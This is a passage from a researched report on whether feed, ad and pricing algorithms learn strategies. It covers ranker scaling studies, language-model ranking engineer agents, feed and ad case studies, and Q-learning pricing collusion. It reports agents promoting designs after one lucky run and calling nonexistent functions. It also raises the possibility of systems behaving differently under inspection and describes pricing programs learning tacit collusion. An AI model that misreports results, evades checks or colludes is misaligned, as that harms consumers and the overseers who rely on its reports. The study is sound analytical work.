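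Scaling also helped much more when the model's inputs described the content of the ads and posts. Going from one layer to four improved NE by 0.07 percentage points with identity numbers alone, and by about 0.12 points with content features added. Some of those features came from fine-tuned Llama language models, so a ranker can use knowledge from language models without having one at its core.

The large version is too slow to run for every request. When a user does something valuable, such as making a purchase, it processes a long history and stores a summary of 2,048 numbers for the small online model to use. This compression preserves about half of the large model's improvement. In live tests, the combination reduced NE by about 0.25% and raised conversions on Facebook's feed and Reels by 4.3%, worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

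In its August 2026 account of LLaTTE, Meta says the scaling law "shows no signs of saturation". Netflix's experience is more mixed. Its generative recommender treats a user's history as a sequence and predicts what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word, and trains on 2 trillion tokens of behaviour in each retraining cycle. In *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) increased the core of a recommender from 2 million to 1 billion parameters while keeping the data and tests fixed.

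Their measure is mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right title comes first, a half if it comes second, a third if it comes third, and so on. They fitted the curve

P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a),

where N is the number of parameters in the core, P₀ is the ceiling, and N₀ and a determine how performance approaches it. For long-term taste, the fitted ceiling was 0.311, and larger models still had room to improve. For short-term engagement it was 0.604, which the largest models had almost reached. For viewing driven by timing or availability, it was 1.075, although the measure can't exceed 1. The ceilings are therefore approximate, and they also depend on the data and the training objective.

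The Netflix and Meta results are compatible. Meta's straight line has no built-in limit, but NE can't fall below zero, so the line must eventually bend. Ad prediction may be further from its limit than prediction of short-term viewing. The Netflix curve fits its data better than a straight line on all three tasks, though it also has an extra adjustable parameter. A trend measured on one task doesn't predict how larger rankers will perform on another, even within the same company.

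### Rankers built on language models

GEM is a recommendation model enlarged with techniques from language models. In *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this approach from using a pretrained language model as the core of the recommender. A pretrained language model brings abilities that click data was not meant to teach.

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube adapts a Gemini model. YouTube first gives each video a Semantic ID, a short series of codes computed from its content. The first code places the video in one of 2,048 broad groups and later codes narrow the group, so similar videos tend to begin with the same codes. Training also pushes videos that people often watch together toward similar codes.

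He et al. then add the codes to the language model's vocabulary and continue training it on about 260 billion tokens. Half the examples come from viewing histories and half from material about the videos, such as a sentence that links a code to a title. A final round of training teaches the model to produce the code of the video that a user clicked next. For this round, they sample examples according to a hand-written reward for each click.

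YouTube uses PLUM to find candidate videos, which other models then rank. The neural network makes up 90% of PLUM's parameters, compared with 0.4% in the older candidate-finder, which was mostly lookup tables. But PLUM needs less than 55% of the older model's training compute, because it learns from far fewer examples. Adding PLUM's candidates raised clicks on the recommendation panel by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for Shorts, compared with adding the same number of candidates from the old system.

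To test how much of this comes from Gemini, He and colleagues trained four versions and counted how often the next video appeared among ten candidates. A model that started from random weights and went straight to the final round of training scored 0.19, and one that started from Gemini scored 0.23. With the middle stage of training on histories and descriptions, the scores were 0.27 and 0.28, so Gemini's head start had mostly disappeared. After that middle stage, the model can still write ordinary text and learn a simple task from a few examples. In service, however, it produces video codes, so it has no obvious way to use that ability.

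Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, measured how much general ability language models keep after being trained to make recommendations. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes its openly released models, which are built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. They represent each item as three codes, each with 8,192 possible values. The team first trained only the parameters for the new codes, then all of the parameters on a mixture of behaviour data and general text. The mixture was meant to stop the models from forgetting what they knew, but their reasoning and ability to follow instructions still declined.

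The team then repaired the damage by fine-tuning the model on instructions, having it answer 200,000 general questions, and adjusting its answers toward those the original Qwen3 would have given. They strongly penalized the model when an item code appeared in a general answer. The scores below are percentages for the finished models with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | OneRec-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | OneRec-1.7B |
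|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.2 | 94.6 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 72.4 | 53.4 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 85.8 | 78.9 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 54.8 | 49.1 | 39.1 | 28.3 |

Mathematical ability was almost unchanged, while both model sizes lost about 19 points on broad knowledge. A company that cared only about recommendations would have little reason to make these repairs, and its model would probably keep less general ability. In this case, training on behaviour reduced general ability, the opposite of capability creep.

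However, after fine-tuning, the model often reasoned coherently, step by step, about complicated recommendation requests, although none of its recommendation examples had taught it to. The ability came from general data and carried over to recommendation without anyone specifying it. This is still a long way from strategy, but it shows that developers can't list a backbone's abilities in a new task from that task's training examples.

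OpenOneRec's last training stage is reinforcement learning, but it doesn't reward the model for changing what users do later. The reward is 1 if the model's output contains an item that the user went on to choose, and 0 otherwise. That choice is already in the log, so the model's output can't affect it.

### Agents that redesign rankers

Language models also improve rankers without being part of them, as the agents at YouTube do. Meta (2026) has built a Ranking Engineer Agent that proposes changes to ads models, starts training runs, fixes failures and plans the next round. It shuts down during each run and resumes when the results arrive, so one project can last for weeks. With its help, three engineers prepared launch proposals for eight models, work that had previously taken two engineers per model. Meta also says the agent doubled average accuracy over baseline approaches on six models.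 Mature rankers usually improve by fractions of a percent, so the figure more likely refers to the size of the improvement than to accuracy itself.

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara et al., 2026) describes a similar system at Meta in more detail. The agent's best result on an experimental model was a 2.56% cut in prediction error, measured offline. It did best when it took a technique that had worked on one model and tried it on a similar one. It keeps shared notes for this purpose, so a design with an unnoticed side effect could also spread from model to model.

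The agent sometimes called functions that didn't exist, or promoted a design after a single lucky run. Adding a few words of competitive pressure to the prompt could also change how hard it searched. Such prompts produced the largest improvement of any configuration when the agent was running on Claude Sonnet 4.0, but with GPT-5 it became more cautious and lost most of its gains.

People make more of the decisions at Meta than at YouTube. Meta's engineers approve the hypotheses, experiments, computing budget and results. They also revise the final proposal, which then goes through the normal review. At YouTube, people supply only the first idea and the final review, and users can encounter a design before any engineer has looked at it. *EvoRec* (2026), a research framework, goes further and aims for "human-free operation".

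Wang and colleagues report that YouTube's agents cost about $20,000 in language-model use over six months, and that their average improvement on the site-wide metric was larger than that of 64% of recent launches by human engineers. In two weeks, the agents also found reward settings that improved two metrics at once, which people had tried and failed to do for several months.

The agents' work on rewards deserves the closest attention because the reward defines the ranker's goal. The agents can't compare two rewards by training error, since a simpler reward is easier to predict. They first use substitutes, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time, and live tests on the company's business metrics come later. A reward that favours long watching can therefore do well in the first comparison before anyone has asked users whether they are satisfied.

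### Better prediction or strategy?

The scaling studies provide good evidence of better prediction. Xiong and colleagues' scaling curves come from records of traffic that the experimental models had not influenced, so a model couldn't lower its error by changing the people in those records. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the curves measure learning but not steering.

In its final test, Netflix ran its new model for a week on real requests from a million users without letting it affect what they saw, so the results can't come from influencing viewers. Compared with the 2-million-parameter model, the new one scored 22.5% higher on long-term taste, 11.3% higher on short-term engagement and 7.4% higher on viewing driven by timing. For new titles, the gain was 28.1%. The new model also had a different training objective and a better way of handling new titles, so size can't explain all of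 the gains.

Meta's 4.3% rise in conversions is harder to interpret, because the model was choosing what people saw. Some may have found a product they already wanted, while others may have bought something they would otherwise have ignored. Ads are meant to persuade, so even the second kind of sale needn't involve a strategy by the ranker. Distinguishing strategy from good matching would require a retraining experiment like the one in the video feed example.

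Predicting further ahead is also different from planning. Netflix often stores recommendations and shows them hours later, when the viewer may have already finished the title the model predicted. Xu and colleagues at Netflix therefore train the model on several titles that the viewer goes on to watch, with a weight that halves every hour. This improved the ranking score by 22–28% for recommendations stored for 48 hours. The model now forecasts later behaviour better, but training never rewards it for causing that behaviour.

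Greater scale supplies some of what a system needs to plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could polarize users only because it had a record of how they had responded, and the large version of LLaTTE takes in histories thousands of events long. If a company trained such a model on a long-run reward, as YouTube's ranker already is, training would reward planning and the model would have the information to do it. Larger models would probably make this combination more capable, but the studies of scale don't test it. They also provide no evidence that larger rankers anticipate rivals' reactions or behave differently under inspection.

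A language-model backbone raises a separate problem because it might already have some strategic ability when a company adopts it. That ability wouldn't count as capability creep, because the company chose the backbone on a particular date and a reviewer could test it before it was trained on any user data. If companies test only the current model, they can lose track of which abilities came with the backbone, especially when they replace the backbone and update the behaviour data at the same time.

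He and colleagues' comparison of four models suggests a way to tell whether a system's abilities came from its pretrained backbone or from retraining. Engineers could train one copy from the backbone and another from random weights, using the same behaviour data and rewards. A strategy that appeared in both copies would not need the backbone. If it appeared only in the first, engineers would also have to test the original backbone to find out whether it already had the strategy or only helped it develop during retraining.

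## How has the behaviour of feeds and ad systems changed?

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial feed to see which of its behaviours persist, so they have to rely on company announcements, engineers' papers, leaked documents and experiments on users. This evidence often shows what a system did and roughly when it changed, but is less reliable about why, because a new objective, a different audience or a learned strategy can each change the same metric.

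### YouTube, from clicks to hours

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. That year the company began to favour videos that people kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20% immediately after the change. In 2017 YouTube announced that people were watching a billion hours a day, about ten times the 2012 figure.

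The fall in views is easy to explain because it came immediately after people changed the objective, and we would expect that change to reduce views. The growth in viewing is harder to attribute, since phones, internet connections and YouTube's catalogue all improved over the same years. Watch time is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true.

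YouTube later extended the reward beyond the single video. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that picks a shortlist from millions of videos for a separate model to rank. YouTube trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that adds up what the user does over the next 4 to 10 hours. Training ran continuously and included new user activity within a day.

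The main technical problem was that the log recorded the choices of earlier systems. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system shows the worst item ten times in 55 and the best item once. Ordinary training on this log produces a system that shows each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best item then gets less than 5% of showings, while the two middle items get about 14% each. Training finds the best item if it weights each logged choice by π/β, where π is the new model's probability of making that choice and β is the old system's.

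On live traffic, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the videos the old system suggested most often. Total viewing time did not change significantly, but the number of videos watched rose by 0.53%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater enjoyment, although people may have just watched a little less of each video. A second correction, which accounted for a page showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%.

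The reward favoured planning, but the training method made long plans hard to learn. To keep the calculation stable, the engineers corrected the logged data for the older system's choices only at the current recommendation, so the hours of viewing that followed still reflected those choices. The model could learn that a certain video tends to come before a long evening of viewing, but training gave no direct credit for a sequence like the three-phase policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the early steps increase the reward only if the recommender itself takes the later ones.

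Repeated retraining weakens that limit, because each new log contains more of the follow-up choices that recent versions made. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the correction across several steps, so that later rewards count for more when the new model would have made the same later choices.

Both versions in each of YouTube's tests had the same reward, so a changed objective can't explain the gains. Better matching or some planning could explain them, but the published results don't separate the two. The gains also can't be added up to a total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that each improved version became the control for the next test.

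Critics have often accused YouTube's recommender of leading viewers toward politically extreme videos. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, cite later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through outside links and their own subscriptions. This suggests viewers' demand as a rival explanation, though not a complete one, because earlier recommendations may have influenced what people subscribed to.

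### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used internal documents to report in the Wall Street Journal how engineers had scored these interactions. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. These points were then adjusted by multipliers that depended on how the people were connected.

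People also comment when they argue. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had become more negative in response to the new ranking, and one Polish party's team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had linked the angry emoji to misinformation and toxic posts. When the company cut that emoji's weight to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and were just as active.

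An objective set by people explains most of this. Engineers chose the weights, and changing a weight changed what users saw. The parties' reaction came from outside the system, and it would have put more angry content in feeds even if Facebook had never retrained its models.

One part of the formula came closer to planning because it valued delayed effects by design. It scored a post partly on the interactions that Facebook expected further down a chain of reshares. Engineers removed this part for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other posts if it would materially reduce the interaction metric. A person was therefore deciding which changes to launch, using a rule that protected the metric.

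Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some ways, and that an integrity team worked to find and limit such effects. In October 2026 Meta began letting Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Trattner notes that the system combines these requests with its existing signals, which leaves users unsure when a request might lose its effect.

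### The 2020 election study and its moving control group

Meta and university researchers ran the largest experiment on Facebook's feed during the 2020 US election. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the part that tested feed ranking covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From September 24 to December 23, some saw posts in reverse chronological order while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

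Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023, and Tech Policy Press summarizes them. The chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The feed had no detectable effect on polarization. Some readers concluded that Facebook's ranking protected users from misinformation.

But the ranked feed changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from unreliable sources less visible. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day, November 3.

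Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could explain part of this gap. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% from election day on, which was 51 of the experiment's 91 days, that share would have averaged about 68 without them, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. If the cut applied throughout the experiment, the gap without it would have been about 22%.

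On these assumptions the ranked feed still showed less untrustworthy content, but the difference was smaller. The calculation is approximate because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated the news outlets that people linked to, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. A surge of election rumours may also have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

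Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The dispute has continued, and *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

The same problem can affect other feed experiments, which measure the difference between two systems during certain weeks. If the company keeps changing one of them, the result is an average over several systems, perhaps none of which is still in use. The researchers registered their plan in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know the timing or exact effects of most of the 63 changes.

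A second team can't check the result by repeating the experiment either. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, points out that the experiment took place before Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are watching. They don't accuse Meta of doing so, but to an outsider such a change would look the same as a model that had learned to avoid checks.

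### X in 2023

Researchers ran two experiments on X, which was still called Twitter during the first, without relying on the company. In the first, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users over two weeks in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each user. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

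The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. Partisanship and hostility toward the other political side were each 0.24 standard deviations higher, and readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but the users in this study did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

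Milli and colleagues then selected tweets from the same pool based on what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, though it may have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's views. Because the users and the pool stayed the same, the result suggests that the engagement objective was the cause.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test designs partly on whether users return, and good moods should bring users back. Instead, readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. If repeated testing affected the feed's emotional tone, it did not do so by favouring calmer content.

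The second experiment measured changes in users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, split by which feed people had used before the experiment.

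| Outcome | Switched from chronological to ranked | Switched from ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the right column are. Turning on the ranked feed changed people's opinions, and turning it off did not reverse the change.

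The likely reason is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it was 20% more likely to show a conservative post, 3% more likely to show a liberal one and 58% less likely to show a post from a news organization. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

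This helps explain why the 2020 study didn't find an effect on polarization. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, many of which they may have found through years of ranked recommendations. Switching off the ranking for three months doesn't show what the user would think if the ranking had never existed. However, the people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it, and may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

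This feed case comes closest to a system that changes its own future inputs. The people who stayed on the chronological feed provide an estimate of how users would have changed anyway, which the simulations in an earlier section had to assume. Users on the ranked feed changed more than that group did, and their engagement rose. But a feed that simply picks engaging posts will also lead people to follow whoever writes them. A strategic feed would choose those posts partly because the new follows would increase engagement later. The results are consistent with both explanations.

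Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that Elon Musk's preferences are another possible cause. They also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. His preferences are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Ads that reach audiences nobody chose

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and the platform then decides which of those people see it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested how the platform decides by giving different ads the same target audience. They spent more than $8,500 on ads. The audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

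The experiments separated two causes, one of which is probably competition between advertisers. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads on different budgets, the campaigns with the smallest budgets reached audiences that were more than 55% male, and those with the largest reached audiences that were less than 45% male. Other advertisers probably bid more for women, so campaigns with small budgets lose those auctions.

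The other cause is the platform's prediction of who will respond. Meta scores each ad in an auction by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will act, and then adding a quality score. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 for a job ad, and the model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Without the quality score, the ad is worth 20 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 10 cents in one for a woman's. If the best competing ad is always worth 15 cents, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. An auction can therefore turn a modest difference in predictions into an almost completely segregated audience.

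Ali and colleagues tested when the prediction takes effect by making stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences, so software must have classified the images that users couldn't see. This skew is a learned pattern, but nothing suggests that it is a strategy, because predicting clicks benefits the system without any later effect on users.

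Facebook responded to a federal housing discrimination lawsuit by saying the government had "no evidence" that ad delivery created discrimination. In a 2022 settlement, however, the company agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. Meta applied it first to housing ads and later to job and credit ads. The Justice Department announced that a court would oversee compliance until June 27, 2026. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that an outside reviewer found the system had met the agreed standards.

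The correction adjusts the bid and leaves the prediction unchanged. A separate model, trained on past data, raises or lowers bids to bring an ad's audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. Under the settlement, the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' actual and expected shares of views. If an ad's expected audience is half men and half women and its actual views split 40 to 60, the gap is 10%.

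Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent test of this system with real ads, reported in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They placed 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the correction on. In all 18 tests for race, the gap was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. But corrected ads reached about 10% fewer people on average and cost about 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, both the over-served and the under-served group saw the ad less when the correction was on.

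The settlement permits this because it counts views rather than people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would score as perfectly balanced. The settlement also counts a small campaign the same as a large one. Imana and colleagues calculate that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, which the 10% target for race would allow, 79% of views could escape correction. They don't show that Meta does this. The system met the target that lawyers and engineers wrote, and the problems came from what the target left out. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's method.

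The correction was also much weaker for job and credit ads, where no settlement required it. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the correction, 55–60% Black when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% Black when they labelled it as a housing ad. *Into the Unknown* (2026) adds that the system covers only Meta's own platforms, and only ads that are in these categories or that advertisers choose to label that way.

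European equality bodies have reached similar conclusions about job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, Dotto reported for CNN. That October, France's Défenseur des Droits found indirect sex discrimination and gave Meta three months to propose remedies, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was assessing its options, NDTV reported.

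### More scam ads for people who click on them

Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in November 2025 on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. In late 2024, the company projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, according to one document. People who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, according to the documents, because the system personalizes ads to users' interests.

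Ad models such as GEM learn from what people click, so when someone clicks on a fake investment offer, the model predicts that they are more likely to click on the next one. This feedback loop needs no planning, and the people most easily fooled by scams may end up seeing the most scams, even if every prediction is accurate.

People at Meta chose how much fraud its ad system would allow. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for ads, to deter them. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. A limit like this would also affect which improvements to the ad system could launch.

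Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

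### Sorting the cases

None of the ten cases in the table shows a learned strategy. An objective or setting that people chose best explains seven of them, and the system's surroundings best explain one. Outsiders can't determine the cause of the other two. The general test requires retraining a system without credit for later effects. None of these investigations did that, so their results don't show that learned strategies are rare.

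| Date | Case | Best explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | YouTube favours watch time | Set by people | Views fell at once when the objective changed |
| 2018 | YouTube's reward over several hours | Can't be decided | Gains could come from matching or planning |
| 2018 | Facebook's points for interaction | Set by people | Exposure to misinformation changed with the weights |
| 2019 | Ad audiences vary with budget | Surroundings | The same ad reached more men on a small budget |
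| 2019 | Ad audiences vary with content | Set by people | The auction rewards predicted responses |
| 2020 | Facebook's feed during the election study | Set by people | Meta made 63 emergency changes |
| Early 2023 | Twitter's feed amplifies anger | Set by people | A different objective on the same tweets reduced it |
| Summer 2023 | X's feed changes opinions and follows | Can't be decided | Users changed, but nobody could retrain the model |
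| 2023–25 | Meta's correction for skewed ads | Set by people | It met a target that counted views, not people |
| 2025 | Scam ads follow people who click | Set by people | Personalization by clicks and a 95% threshold for bans |

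## Do pricing and trading algorithms learn to collude or manipulate?

Economists who study pricing software can build and retrain it themselves, which outsiders can't do with a commercial recommendation feed. In a simulated market, they can force a program to cut its price, look up how its rival would respond in any situation, and retrain both programs to value only immediate profits.

Researchers are looking for tacit collusion, in which prices or profits stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover firms whose software learns to set such prices by trial and error.

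### Two programs that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the best-known experiment. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, and firm i's share of customers is

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

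where the 1 stands for customers who buy neither product. The firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.22 a period. This is the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. But if one firm drops to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92, it earns 0.41 and the rival earns 0.20. Each firm therefore has a reason to undercut the other, unless it would later lose more than it gained.

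The programs use Q-learning. Each keeps a table with one row for every situation, meaning the pair of prices charged in the last period, and one column for every price it could charge next. That makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price a in situation s. After each period, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

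new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest entry in the new situation's row].

The learning rate α is 0.15, and the discount rate δ (γ in earlier sections) is 0.95. Suppose the old entry is 6.0, the program earns 0.34, and the best entry in the new row is 6.4. The bracket is then 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.42, and the entry rises to 6.06. A price cut that earns 0.41 can still end up with a low entry if it tends to lead to situations with low entries.

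A program can learn about undercutting only by trying it. Each program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to choosing the price with the highest entry. In the runs that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the chance of a random choice was 67% after 100,000 periods and fell to 1% after about 1.15 million. A session ended when neither program's choices had changed for 100,000 periods in a row.

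Across 1,000 sessions, average final profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A common final price, 1.78, was only about two thirds of the way to the monopoly price, but it brought profits 87% of the way to the monopoly level because profits change little near the monopoly price. Profits were 64% of the way there with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained programs to undercut its rival for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The researchers describe this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. The forced cut reduced the undercutting program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable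 in more than 95% of cases.

They also retrained the programs in settings where a threat of punishment would have little or no effect. With δ at 0.35, later losses counted for little, and the profit gain fell to 16%, close to the 12% or so that rounding prices to the 15 options can produce by itself. Programs that couldn't punish anyone because they had no memory of past prices also priced close to the competitive level. By the test for strategy in the first section, this is good evidence that the high prices depended on later consequences.

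The profit gain rose slightly as δ fell below 0.35, which fits less well because the programs then cared even less about the future. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because δ also affects how fast the programs learn.

### Punishment or unfinished learning?

A program might also charge a high price because it never learned that undercutting its rivals would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, whose programs restricted competition even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) offers a theory of how this can happen. Prices lock in once Q-learning programs stop experimenting, and the paper derives a minimum probability that they lock in above the competitive level. Economists call this "spurious" collusion, to distinguish it from "genuine"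 collusion, which is sustained by rewards and punishments.

The forced price cut was supposed to distinguish between these interpretations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same result. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, and the forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs. They then froze the programs and ran further tests, most of which count against interpreting the rival's price cut as punishment.

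In 960 pairs, the rival still cut its price when the other program was forced to *raise* its own. A rule that responds to any price change can be part of a valid punishment scheme, but this one does not distinguish cheating from other price changes.

The return to high prices may also be automatic. Two frozen tables determine the next pair of prices from the last one, so the researchers could trace where each of the 225 situations led. For 914 pairs of tables, all 225 led to the same final pattern, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation.

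The most damaging result is that the programs could have earned more by cheating. The original test makes a program cut its price once and then go back to its old table, which is a poor way to cheat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each program's partner, allowing for everything the partner would do in response. This plan raised profits by 17.5% on average. On this evidence, prices stayed high because the programs never tried the right kind of cheating.

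Finally, when the researchers paired programs that had trained with different partners, average prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. They also matched the programs with a scripted rival that keeps its price high until a competitor undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it.

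Some evidence still supports the punishment interpretation. After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less before their prices recovered, and Calvano and colleagues argue that this would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level. Their argument rules out a smooth drift, but a program that sets prices from a lookup table can return to its earlier price by any path, including one that first goes lower. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports punishment in every simulation run it retained, but it retained only runs that had reached equilibrium play, which excluded the runs most likely to contradict the finding.

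The two teams also disagree about how close the programs come to playing optimally. Calvano and colleagues found that both programs were playing best responses in about half of sessions, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in one of 1,024 pairs. The later team suspects that the earlier check considered only one-step changes. Differences in training explain part of the gap, since five pairs trained under the original stopping rule could have gained 10.4% by playing optimally, instead of 17.5%, but five pairs are too few to settle the matter.

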